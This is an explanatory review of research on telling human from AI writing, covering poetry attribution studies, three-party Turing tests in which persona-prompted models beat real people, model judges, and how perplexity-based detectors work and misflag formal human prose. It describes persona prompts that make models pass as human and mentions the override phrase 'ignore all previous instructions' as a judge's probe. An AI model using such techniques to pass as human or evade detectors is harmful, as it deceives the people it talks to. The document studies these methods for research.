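
Readers of poetry mostly take quality as a sign that a person wrote the poem. The more they like a poem, the more likely they are to say that a human wrote it. This misleads them when they prefer the machine's poems, and in some experiments it has made their guesses less accurate than chance.

The best-known evidence comes from Brian Porter and Edouard Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). They chose five fairly short poems by each of ten poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare, T.S. Eliot, Sylvia Plath and Dorothea Lasky, the only one still living. According to *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024), Porter and Machery then asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five for each, however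 bad. Each of 1,634 people read the ten poems associated with one poet and guessed which were real.

Readers guessed correctly 46.6% of the time. With more than 16,000 guesses, that is too far below 50% to be chance, so something about these poems must have misled them.

In a second experiment, 696 other people rated ten of the poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Porter and Machery told one group that people had written the poems, told another that an AI had, and told a third nothing. According to Nature Asia's press release (2024), the group told that an AI had written the poems rated them lower on 13 of the 14 qualities than the group told that people had, regardless of who had actually written them. But the group told nothing preferred the AI's poems.

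Porter and Machery think people liked the AI-generated poems because they were easy to understand. Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* reprints an imitation of Plath that begins "The air is thick with tension" and is plainly about misery from start to finish. A reader with little time for poetry can understand it and enjoy it. Because readers expect to prefer human poetry, they conclude that a person wrote the poem they enjoyed.

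Difficult poems have the opposite problem, since a reader who can't follow one may take it for machine nonsense. Readers most often mistook Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript" for a machine's work. One complained that it didn't make sense or "COME FROM SOMEONE THAT HAS FEELINGS". In Jakesch and colleagues' study, readers of self-descriptions also took nonsense as a sign of a machine, and they were right to. In these poems, though, what looked like nonsense was often just hard to understand.

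Davis accepts this explanation but objects to the word "indistinguishable", because a crude rule about form separates the poems well. The rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a series of four-line stanzas that rhyme in pairs or on alternate lines. It identifies about 88% of ChatGPT's poems and wrongly flags six of the 50 human ones, five of which are Shakespeare's sonnets, for a likelihood ratio of about 7. Davis wrote the rule after looking at the poems, which inflates its accuracy on them, but it also correctly classified 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology from 1987. Readers therefore failed to use a valid cue, which was a habit of ChatGPT's, like the overused words in chatbots' articles. Davis expects that people would do very well if they saw five examples of each kind first.

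### How liking a poem leads to the wrong answer

*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the answers of the 230 people who rated the poems' quality from 1 to 7 without knowing who wrote them. After rating each poem, they guessed whether its author was a human or an AI. They gave the machine's poems an average of 5.30 and the human ones 4.18. They called 61% of the machine's poems human and only 55% of the human ones, so they were right 47.3% of the time.

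Chen and colleagues found that for each extra point people gave a poem, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to then guess that a human wrote it. The analysis compared different people's answers about the same poem and adjusted for some people saying "human" more often than others. The increase was almost the same for machine poems (11.7) as for human ones (11.4).

The difference in ratings is enough to bring accuracy below 50%. The machine's poems were rated 1.12 points higher. If each point makes readers 11.5 percentage points more likely to call a poem human, they would call the machine's poems human about 13 percentage points more often than the human poets' poems. If nothing else affected their guesses, they would be right about 43.6% of the time. This estimate assumes that ratings relate to guesses in the same way across poems as they do across readers of one poem. Readers actually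 did a little better, so other cues must have helped them somewhat.

Readers made the same mistake as the judge in the first section's invented example who called flawless texts human. Quality was a valid cue, but they took it as a sign of a person when it was a sign of a machine.

But quality was a sign of a machine only because of the human poems the experiment used. There were just five, by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky. Davis suggests that readers might have liked more accessible poets better, such as Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker. If readers had liked the human poems more, assuming that the poems they liked were by humans would have helped them identify the human poems.

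Chen and colleagues found a similar link in a much larger test, in which 11,123 readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten judged whether people or AI had made 50 pictures and named a favourite. After similar adjustments, participants were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, and the link was positive for all 50 pictures. Participants correctly identified 87% of their human-made favourites but only 32% of their AI-made ones. Others who judged the same pictures were right about 65% of the human-made ones and 54% of the AI-made ones.

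When asked about their main strategy, 477 participants said that they assumed technically impressive art was made by AI. Even these participants were 17.1 percentage points more likely to say a picture was made by a human if it was their favourite.

### Does enjoyment come before belief?

A link between liking a poem and judging it human doesn't prove that readers use quality as a cue, because they may first decide that a person wrote the poem and enjoy it more for that reason. Labels do have this effect. People told that named poets had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than people told that an AI program had. Among people told nothing, readers rated the poems they believed to be human 0.89 points higher than the ones they attributed to AI.

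If belief about authorship drives enjoyment, the link between the two should be strongest among people who care most about human authorship. The picture test fits this prediction. The link was 24.8 percentage points among people with the lowest opinion of AI art and 16.6 among those with the highest.

Still, 16.6 points is a lot for people who like AI art. Chen and colleagues' second explanation is that people believe art requires a mind that feels and intends things, so when a poem moves them, they infer that such a mind wrote it. This predicts a link even among people with nothing against AI. It also predicts that some will give a poem's merit as their reason for thinking it human, and a few do. Chen and colleagues searched 5,238 comments from Porter and Machery's first experiment for words related to themes such as beauty, emotion and meaning. Only 8.5% of the comments contained them,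 but 90% of those accompanied a "human" verdict.

A third possibility is that something else about a work makes people both like it more and believe a person made it. Recognition of famous paintings doesn't seem to explain the link, because it was just as strong for AI-made pictures and among people who had seen none of the 50 pictures before. A sense that the artist meant something is harder to rule out, because AI-made pictures can give that impression too.

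People may also want their answers to be consistent, and might feel awkward about attributing a poem to a program after praising it. If so, their ratings and attributions should be linked whichever question comes first, and an earlier experiment with 65 people and 60 images found that the order made no difference.

Readers use quality as a cue only if the second explanation is right. Readers in the poetry experiment gave their ratings first, which seems to favour that explanation. But the consent form had already mentioned authorship, and readers could have formed a suspicion while reading, before they rated the poem.

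Readers' belief that a poem was human can't explain much of the machine's lead in the ratings, though. They called its poems human only about 6 percentage points more often, and if calling a poem human added 0.89 points to its rating, that would account for about 0.05 points of the 1.12-point lead. Readers must have preferred the machine's poems mostly for other reasons, such as their simplicity.

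Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to separate the first two explanations. Researchers would tell some participants that their enjoyment might have an irrelevant cause. If people had been using enjoyment as evidence of who wrote the poem, they should then trust it less, and the link between enjoyment and belief should weaken. If belief comes first, being told this should change little.

### Czech stanzas and Japanese haiku

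*The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Czech with a newer model. The researchers cut existing poems at a natural break and had GPT-4.5 write another stanza. Then 126 Czech speakers each judged 16 stanzas, some by the model and some from the original poems, without seeing both versions of any stanza. Participants guessed the author before rating the stanza, while those in the English experiment did the reverse.

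Readers correctly identified whether a person or a machine had written a stanza 45.8% of the time. Marklová and colleagues call this chance, but their 95% confidence interval runs from 43.3% to 48.3%, so it is probably a little worse than chance. Readers also rated how much they liked each stanza on a scale from 0 to 4. The machine's stanzas averaged 2.0 and the human ones 1.4. The same ratings averaged 2.3 for stanzas readers *thought* were written by a person and 1.0 for those they thought were written by a machine.

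The kind of poem helps to explain readers' errors in the experiment. Readers scored 51.4% on the half of the stanzas that came from nonsense verse, but only 40.2% on the rest, which came from contemporary poems, mostly in free verse. They thought the machine's contemporary stanzas made much more sense than the human ones (2.49 against 1.61), which fits Porter and Machery's idea that people mistake difficulty for a machine's incoherence. The human stanzas came from the middle of longer poems, so they may have seemed more obscure than they would in context.

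Readers again didn't use form as a clue. GPT-4.5 often rhymed when continuing contemporary poems that didn't. Marie Iljašenko's poem, for example, is about old acquaintances meeting among tanks of jellyfish, and the model continued it with the sort of rhymes found in clichéd love poetry.

Readers of haiku also tend to attribute the poems they like to people, but this has misled them less. Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, showed 144 students at Japanese universities a mixture of prize-winning haiku and haiku by one of six AI models. When a student had called one haiku human and another AI, a statistical model could use the student's ratings of the two to identify which one the student had called human about 79% of the time. But the ratings were almost useless for predicting whether a student's verdict was correct.

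| Poems | Which ones readers rated higher | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---:|
| English poems, ChatGPT-3.5 | The machine's | 47.3% |
| Czech stanzas, GPT-4.5 | The machine's | 45.8% |
| Japanese haiku, GPT-5 | Neither, by much | 49.3% |

All three groups of readers associated work they liked with a human author. Their accuracy fell below chance where they preferred the machine's work and stayed near chance where they had no clear preference. This pattern would be expected if every group took quality as a sign of a human author and only the reliability of that sign changed, but the experiments also differed in language, length and much else.

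The newest models in these poetry experiments are GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 2.5, and both now have successors. Students judged Gemini's haiku correctly 50.3% of the time, though the figure for each model rests on only 288 guesses. Haiku by three smaller models were easier to identify, with accuracy between 59% and 67%. Oddi and colleagues suspect that readers still expect machine poetry to be clumsy. If so, readers may become less inclined to attribute good poems to people as they get used to better machine poems.

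### Do experts make the same mistake?

Experience with poetry hasn't helped readers much so far. Porter and Machery's more experienced readers did no better than the others. In Chen and colleagues' reanalysis, the link between a poem's rating and the verdict on its authorship was no weaker among people who write poetry, at 13.2 percentage points per rating point. Literary background made no difference in the Czech experiment either, but only nine of its 126 participants had an advanced or professional background.

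In *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) coached GPT-4 for seven months as if it were in a poetry workshop, criticising its drafts and asking for revisions. They then tested whether 50 humanities students and graduates could tell its Hebrew poems from those of established poets. Readers called 54% of the established poets' poems human, and 52% of the model's. These readers knew more about literature than most people, but few would count as experts on poetry. Poems from a model with months of expert coaching are also a harder test than ChatGPT's first five attempts.

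Experts might identify authorship better than ordinary readers even if both groups attribute the better passage to a person, because they prefer different passages. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers with graduate training competed with three models at imitating acclaimed authors. When the models worked only from prompts and examples, expert judges preferred the human version in 82.7% of comparisons, while ordinary readers preferred the AI version. After the models were trained on those authors' complete works, experts preferred the AI versions too. Attributing the preferred passage to a person would therefore usually have led experts to the right answer about the prompted models and ordinary readers to the wrong one. This is a prediction, because the figures measure only which passage the judges preferred.

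Knowing about AI may help readers recognise machine writing more than knowing about literature does. In *Bot or not*, a study of short stories, people who said they knew a lot about AI guessed authorship more accurately, but people who said they knew a lot about fiction did not. Similarly, Russell and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were very good at recognising machine-written articles.

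### Short stories and longer fiction

Results for prose fiction are similar but less consistent. In the first part of *Bot or not*, 1,498 people rated a machine-written story better and more absorbing than a human one, and rated either story higher when told that a person had written it. Another 905 people guessed the author no better than chance. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI* (2026) reports that they were right 39% of the time in one test and 52% in the other. Only the first score resembles the results for English and Czech poetry.

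*The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* (Lawrence, 2025) reports an informal test with even shorter stories. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence asked visitors to his blog to rate eight pieces of flash fiction and guess whether each was by a human or AI. ChatGPT wrote four of them, and Lawrence, Robin Hobb and two other established novelists wrote the rest. Most voters guessed correctly on three stories and incorrectly on three others, and the remaining two were too close to call. ChatGPT's stories got higher ratings on average. However, the voters chose to take part, and the published totals don't show whether the people who liked a story were the ones who thought a human wrote it.

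Lawrence thinks AI writing gets worse as it gets longer, and that humans would have clearly won with novellas of 20,000 words, but he couldn't find enough people to read them. Readers of a whole novel would have more chances to notice repetition or a forgotten plot line, so these results may not apply to books.

Stories do contain valid cues to authorship. *StoryScope* (2026) compared human stories with those of five models on the same 10,272 prompts. A program that used only narrative choices could tell them apart with a score of 93.9% on a standard measure of accuracy, even after the researchers had edited the style. The human writers tended to make rarer choices. A reader who judges mainly by enjoyment could easily miss this, because an unusual plot isn't necessarily more enjoyable.

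### Polish, merit and moral advice

Readers can admire a poem's beauty and still distrust its smoothness. Chen and colleagues also searched the comments for phrases such as "too perfect" and "too smooth". People who used them judged the work human only 19% of the time for poems and 28% for pictures. Such comments were rare (0.7% for poems and 1.4% for pictures), but they suggest that "quality" covers at least two cues, which people use in opposite directions.

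People may expect machines to reason well and feel nothing, and so take a careful argument as a sign of a machine and a moving poem as a sign of a person. This could explain why moral advice seems different from poetry, if people did recognise GPT-4's answers in Aharoni and colleagues' study because they were better. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that people attribute experience and intention more to humans than to machines, but nobody has shown that this accounts for the difference. There may also be no difference to explain, since Garcia and colleagues found that people agreed less with moral answers they believed came from AI, much as readers give lower ratings to poems they attribute to it. Researchers could test the hypothesis by asking people what they expect machines to do well, then having the same people judge both poems and advice.

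## What gives a machine away in conversation?

In a conversation, people can test their ideas about machines by asking questions and comparing the answers. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, gave judges five minutes to do this. Each judge typed messages to two hidden partners at once, one a person and one a program, and then had to say which was the person. Both partners tried to seem human. The study, first released as a preprint in 2025, covers 1,023 games played by 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

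Three of the programs were language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. The fourth was ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that picks out keywords and fits them into stock replies. Jones and Bergen told each language model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. In some games they also gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa a persona prompt, which told the model to write as a young, fairly introverted person who knew a lot about internet culture and used slang.

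| Program | Students chose it as the human | Prolific users chose it | Both groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges who couldn't tell the difference would pick the program as the human half the time. GPT-4.5 was picked much less often than that without a persona, and much more often when it was given a description of a shy young internet user to play. The model and its knowledge were the same in both cases, so its usual manner must have given it away, and the description was enough to change that manner.

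GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, but it had no persona in this experiment. Jones and Bergen cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o with a persona passed for human 77% of the time, although judges there talked to only one partner, with no real person for comparison. The 73% for GPT-4.5 isn't typical of persona prompts, because Jones and Bergen chose the models and the persona after testing seven models and five prompts to see which did best.

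Longer conversations didn't help the judges much. In a later experiment, 205 Prolific users played 396 games of 15 minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it. Judges chose GPT-5 with the persona as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa with the persona 56% and ELIZA 17%. GPT-5's lead over the real people was barely statistically significant. LLaMa had scored 65% with Prolific users in the short games, but a drop of that size could easily be due to chance.

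### What do judges go by?

When giving a reason for each verdict, judges most often cited linguistic style (27%), such as a typo or informal wording, followed by how the conversation flowed (23%). Many just had a gut feeling. A persona prompt changes style more easily than other cues, so the models could fake the cue judges relied on most.

Judges were most accurate when they gave other reasons, such as how a partner handled questions (for example, always answering with another question) or what a partner didn't know. One judge chose a partner who "didn't know something that any AI should know", and another chose a partner who had made an error. These results pool all the programs, so judging by how a partner handled questions may have worked partly because of ELIZA, which often turns a question back on the person who asked it.

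Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of them, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate answers about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face because people have written so much about these experiences. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", but only a few did this, and they may have been better judges anyway.

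ELIZA's successes are odd because its conversation is so poor. Some judges who chose it may not have been paying attention, but others had thought about it. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude", and another found it sarcastic. They expected a machine to be polite and helpful, like the chatbots they knew. ELIZA was neither, so they took its faults for a human personality.

### Why is not knowing something a sign of a person?

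Most people know very little about most subjects, while a language model is trained on more text than anyone could read. Models therefore show ignorance less often than people do, at least when they aren't imitating it.

Suppose a judge asks both partners a question that only 10% of people can answer. One partner answers it and the other doesn't know. How strongly this points to the second partner as the person depends on how often the machine would fail to answer:

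odds = (0.9 × chance that the machine answers) / (0.1 × chance that the machine doesn't)

| How often the machine doesn't answer | Odds that the ignorant partner is the person |
|---:|---:|
| 5% | 171 to 1 |
| 50% | 9 to 1 |
| 90% | 1 to 1 |
| 99% | 1 to 11 |

In the first row, a single well-chosen question is almost enough to tell a person from a machine. An easy question is much less useful. If 90% of people knew the answer and the machine failed 5% of the time, the odds would be only about 2 to 1.

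A machine can make the cue useless by pretending not to know things exactly as often as people really don't know them, just as Turing imagined a machine making deliberate arithmetic mistakes. The last row resembles the 1991 Loebner Prize, where the programs knew less than the people. Judges there were wrong to suspect Cynthia Clay, a human participant, of being a machine because she knew so much, but suspecting very knowledgeable speakers works much better with today's chatbots.

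The quality of ChatGPT-4's answers seems to have given it away in a small experiment. Restrepo Echavarría reported in 2025 that judges correctly told the model from the person in nine of ten three-party tests. The judges said they could tell because the machine's answers were more intelligent. He concluded that ChatGPT-4 fails the Turing test because its intellectual abilities exceed those of individual people.

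Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, disputes the conclusion that the model fails. Ten tests are too few to show how easily judges could recognise the model. Judges who guessed would get nine or more right about 1.1% of the time, so these judges, who got nine right, probably weren't guessing. But their result is compatible with a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

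Later results suggest that a prompt can keep a model from seeming too clever. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), people talked to one partner for five minutes. They judged GPT-4 with a persona to be human 54% of the time, compared with 22% for ELIZA, but still judged real people to be human more often than GPT-4. An interview with a single partner is probably easier for a machine than a direct comparison with a person, but GPT-4.5 with a persona later won most of its direct comparisons too. Restrepo Echavarría's explanation may still apply to models without a persona, since GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lost most of their games without one.

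According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen thinks the models won by making mistakes as a person would, not by showing off their knowledge. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the persona changed the models' slang, personality and apparent knowledge, and nobody tested these changes separately.

### How can a machine seem more human than a person?

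A machine that behaved exactly like the people it competed against would win half its games. GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73%, so judges must have noticed some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, like the readers who thought the poems they preferred were written by humans. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each partner with their own idea of a person and their own idea of an AI. A program can therefore win by seeming more like the judge's idea of a person, or less like the judge's idea of an AI, than a real person does. The real people were at a disadvantage because they had no character to play. Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had pretended to be introverted 19-year-olds who used slang.

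Mistaken ideas about machines had a clear effect in a Finnish experiment. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to struggle in Finnish because there is less Finnish text to learn from and everyday speech differs markedly from the formal written language. In May 2026, 36 people each asked another participant and the model at least three questions, and judged after every pair of answers which one was human. The games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

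In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had decided in advance that the model would pass if judges didn't do significantly better than chance. That standard is easy to meet with so few judges. The result is compatible with long-run accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 68% among judges who reach a decision. The experiment also had no weak program like ELIZA to check that the judges could recognise an obvious machine.

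The reasons for individual judgements are more informative than the overall score:

| Basis of the judgement | Judgements | Right minus wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Language, such as slang, grammar or typos | 58 | −20 |
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories or tastes | 73 | +10 |
| Known or supposed habits of language models | 24 | +7 |
| Access to the physical world | 14 | 0 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −1 |

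In 23 of the judgements, people mentioned colloquial Finnish, always as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. In one game, a judge asked what advice the partners would give their ten-year-old selves. One partner recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The other said to worry less about what people think, using a colloquial verb form and leaving out a comma. The judge noticed both and picked the second answer as the human's, but the model had written it.

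Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks with grammar and vocabulary can't explain the wins in their own results, because a program has to seem more human than a real person to win, not just plausibly human. But if judges go by informality, a program can win by writing more informally than the person. The Finnish judges who relied on colloquial language seem to have lost this way.

Segersven and Henttonen blame the judges' outdated ideas about AI, but they didn't link the judgements to participants' answers about their use of language models, so they couldn't check whether frequent users did better. Jones and Bergen did check, and found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently improved accuracy. The frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study were much better at recognising machine-written articles, but they had also passed a test of that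 skill, and articles are much longer than chat messages.

ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own persona. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked for a prompt that would make a language model convincing. They used the result, adding only an instruction to match the length of the person's answer. The prompt describes a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and is sometimes evasive. It also lists things to avoid, most of which are forms of idealized quality: balanced argument, textbook structure, constant friendly validation, and understanding everything too quickly and perfectly.

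Bergen had said that the earlier models could appear human but might be less able to work out what that required. ChatGPT 5.2 evidently could work this out well, though it had to be asked. Segersven and Henttonen didn't test the model without its prompt, so it's unclear how much the prompt helped.

Machines may still struggle with cultural knowledge in narrower settings. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but wasn't convincing about fear or the discipline of training.

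### Does a persona remove the politeness?

The persona prompts made models' writing less formal, but they may not have made it as unpleasant as people's. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) used 120 Reddit discussions from before ChatGPT about entertainment, gaming, relationships and technology. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 between 0 and 25 of the human comments from each discussion and had it add 15 of its own. The model wrote either without a persona or with one assigned for each comment, which included an age group, a gender, a writing style based on real Reddit users, and five real comments as examples.

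Chakraborty and colleagues counted the total words and the first-person words, such as "I" and "my", in each comment. They measured sentiment with VADER, a program that scores a text from −1 to 1, mainly by adding up ratings for its positive and negative words. They measured toxicity with Detoxify, a trained classifier that estimates from 0 to 1 how likely a comment is to be uncivil or harmful. Neither program can interpret a conversation as a participant would, and VADER would probably score a sarcastic "Great, another update" as positive.

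| Average | People | GPT-5.2 without persona | GPT-5.2 with personas |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Words per comment | 34 | 79 | 36 |
| First-person words per comment | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Toxicity | 0.108 | 0.028 | 0.035 |

Giving GPT-5.2 personas closed the gaps between its comments and people's in length and first-person language. People used about 4.1 first-person words per 100 words, compared with 1.4 for GPT-5.2 without a persona and 4.1 with personas. Raw counts make the first-person gap without a persona look smaller because those comments were so long. Personas removed only about half of the gap in sentiment and less than a tenth of the gap in toxicity.

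Showing the model more of the human discussion didn't close the gap. Without a persona, its average toxicity was 0.012 higher after reading 25 human comments than after reading none, but the gap from people was 0.080. The pattern extends beyond GPT-5.2. Chakraborty and colleagues found that comments on Moltbook, a discussion site where many different AI agents write all the posts, were even more positive and less toxic. Earlier research on behaviour found a similar pattern. According to Stanford's *Study finds ChatGPT's latest bot behaves like humans, only better*, ChatGPT differed from average human behaviour mainly by being more cooperative.

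Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of human comments are rude and 3% of machine comments are. A person is then 3.3 times as likely as a machine to write a rude comment, but a machine is only 1.08 times as likely as a person to write a polite one, because most human comments are polite too. Twenty polite comments in a row would raise that second ratio to about 4.5 if they were independent. A rude comment is therefore fairly good evidence of a person, while politeness is weak evidence of a machine unless it continues over many comments.

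Treating rudeness as a sign of a human, as some judges did with ELIZA, would work better on GPT-5.2 but would fail again on a model told to be rude. GPT-5.2 received only instructions and examples, whereas other researchers have tuned models on real social media replies.

Chakraborty and colleagues also ran a live experiment in which 221 students discussed Thanksgiving, some in groups with AI agents. The agents without a persona asked more questions, and those with one told more personal stories. Some of Jones and Bergen's judges noticed a similar habit in partners who kept asking questions back. The figures for sentiment and toxicity come only from the Reddit simulations, so they don't show how the agents' tone compared with the students'.

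### Can models do better as judges?

In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave language models 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and asked them to pick the conversation in each pair where both speakers were human.

| Judge | Machine had a persona | Machine had none (includes ELIZA) | All pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.0% | 95.8% | 77.9% |
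| GPT-5.5 | 57.6% | 93.4% | 75.9% |
| People in the original games | 39.9% | 68.5% | 54.6% |

The two models were far more accurate than people overall, but the persona reduced their accuracy by more than 35 percentage points, compared with about 29 for people. Even then, they stayed above 50%, while people fell well below it. Weaker models were worse than people overall, and GPT-3.5 scored only 39.9%. Such a low score suggests that it took signs of a machine for signs of a human and vice versa, as GPT-5.4-mini did in Laubrock's study of German chat messages.

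The comparison with people isn't quite fair to either side. The human judges could choose their own questions, while the models had to rely on questions other people had asked. But Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are newer than the models they were judging, and Hager and colleagues note that the two may have been trained on text by those older models. Their training data might even include these conversations, because Jones and Bergen put the transcripts online.

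The detector GPTZero did best, with correct answers for 89.4% of pairs when given only the hidden partners' messages. Its accuracy dropped to 77.4% when it classified each conversation separately, without a second one for comparison. Hager and colleagues report that its performance stayed consistent when the machine had a persona, so informal wording evidently didn't remove the patterns GPTZero uses. Those patterns involve more than which words appear, since a simple program trained on word frequencies scored only 47%.

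GPTZero was right only 59% of the time when the machine was ELIZA, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time. ELIZA's clumsy replies are obviously mechanical to a reader who follows the conversation, but they don't resemble a language model's output. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero is more of a language-model detector than an AI detector.

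## How do automatic detectors use predictability, and whom do they wrongly flag?

Simple detectors flag text when its words are predictable, so they often wrongly flag correct, conventional prose written by people. The best commercial detectors now make this mistake very rarely in English, but many public ones still make it often.

### From word probabilities to perplexity

A language model can score a sentence by the probability it gives each word in turn. These probabilities for "The kettle began to boil" are invented:

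| Word | Probability, given the words before it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---:|---:|
| The | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| kettle | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| began | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| to | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| boil | 0.5 | −0.69 |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence, which is two in a million. Products like this soon become too small to handle, so programs add up the logarithms instead. The sum, −13.12, is the sentence's *log-likelihood*. *Perplexity* turns it into an average per word:

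perplexity = exp(−log-likelihood / number of words) = exp(13.12 / 5) ≈ 13.8

The sentence is as hard to guess as one in which each word came from a list of about 14 equally likely words. Low perplexity means high typicality, so if the kettle began to "sulk" instead, and that word had a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity would rise to about 76.

### Three families of detector

The simplest detectors flag any text whose perplexity falls below a threshold. Choosing that threshold is hard because some kinds of writing are more predictable than others, whoever writes them. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) measured the average surprisal per token (the logarithm of perplexity) of Czech texts. In a collection made up mostly of newspapers and magazines, it averaged 3.30 for human texts and 2.14 for GPT-4o's. If the values follow bell curves, a threshold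 halfway between would classify about 98% of these texts correctly. But thesis abstracts written in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, averaged 2.34, and the same threshold would flag about 85% of them.

Su and colleagues found the same problem in English. A log-likelihood detector was right 64% of the time with a single threshold for all kinds of text, and 84% with a separate threshold for each kind. Both figures overstate its accuracy, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the test data.

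Normalised scores account for how predictable each word is from its context. If a model gives "time" a probability of 0.99 after "once upon a", the word lowers a text's perplexity, but almost anyone would write it, so a normalised score gives it little weight. Fast-DetectGPT compares a text's log-likelihood with the average for words sampled from the model's own predictions at each point, then divides the difference by the standard deviation for those samples. Binoculars divides the text's average surprisal under one model by the average surprisal that a related model's predictions would have at the same points. The assistant-to-base ratio used in reward-based detection also compares two models.

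Classifiers learn from labelled examples of human and machine text. GPTZero and Pangram both work this way, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). Pangram's developers pair human texts with machine texts that closely resemble them, so the classifier can't separate the two by topic.

A classifier may still learn something irrelevant. Al Ali and colleagues trained one that correctly classified 71.6% of essays by Czech schoolchildren, but its accuracy fell to 42.4% when they replaced an unusual kind of space character in the essays with an ordinary space.

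### Why perplexity misjudges polished writers

On a logarithmic scale, the likelihood ratio is a difference:

log(likelihood ratio) = log P(text, if a machine wrote it) − log P(text, if a person wrote it)

A perplexity detector estimates only the first term. This would rank texts correctly if people were equally likely to write any of them, but people write some sentences far more often than others. Here are two invented sentences:

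| Sentence | Probability from a machine | Probability from a person | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct and conventional | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 2 |
| Contains a chatbot's verbal habit | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

A perplexity detector scores the conventional sentence as more likely to be machine-written than the other sentence, because a machine is ten times as likely to produce it. But the conventional sentence is 50 times weaker as evidence of machine authorship. People who write well produce many such sentences, so detectors wrongly flag them disproportionately often.

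The ratio also depends on which people the second term describes. If journalists wrote the conventional sentence once in every 500, the ratio for a journalist would be 0.5, and the sentence would be slight evidence that a person wrote it.

*Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) makes this argument and tests it only on human texts. The table shows how often each score ranked a formal human text as more machine-like than an informal one. A score unaffected by formality would do so 50% of the time.

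| Score | What it measures | Formal text ranked as more machine-like |
|---|---|---:|
| Log-rank | How high each word stood in the model's list of guesses | 90.7% |
| GLTR | How often the writer used the model's top guess | 87.0% |
| Log-likelihood | How probable each word was | 67.5% |
| Binoculars | Normalised surprisal | 45.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Normalised log-likelihood | 32.8% |

The three absolute scores penalise formal writers, but the two normalised ones don't. When Smirnov gradually restored the missing term, the preference for flagging formal texts fell from 78% to 51%. In a further test, a model trained on human writing supplied the missing term. The resulting score correctly ranked 99.2% of pairs of machine texts and *New York Times* articles, up from 83.8%.

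### Do trained classifiers have the same bias?

Smirnov argues that training a classifier mostly doesn't remove the bias, even though nobody tells it to use perplexity, because typicality is the easiest difference to find. When Smirnov compared texts of similar length, 74% to 98% of the output of commercial models from 2025 was more predictable than the median text by a professional human writer. Compared with journalism alone, the range was 87% to 98%.

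These percentages are weaker evidence than they sound, because half of the professionals' texts are also more predictable than the professionals' median. The likelihood ratio for a text more predictable than that median is therefore only between 1.5 and 2.

Smirnov's main detector is built on ELECTRA, a small language model that turns each text into a list of numbers. Before ELECTRA was trained to detect machine text, a simple classifier using those numbers ranked 75.2% of human-machine pairs correctly when the text came from unfamiliar generators. The fully trained detector ranked 83.1% correctly, so about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing existed before that training. Smirnov concludes that training mainly amplifies a scale from unusual to typical text that was already present in ELECTRA.

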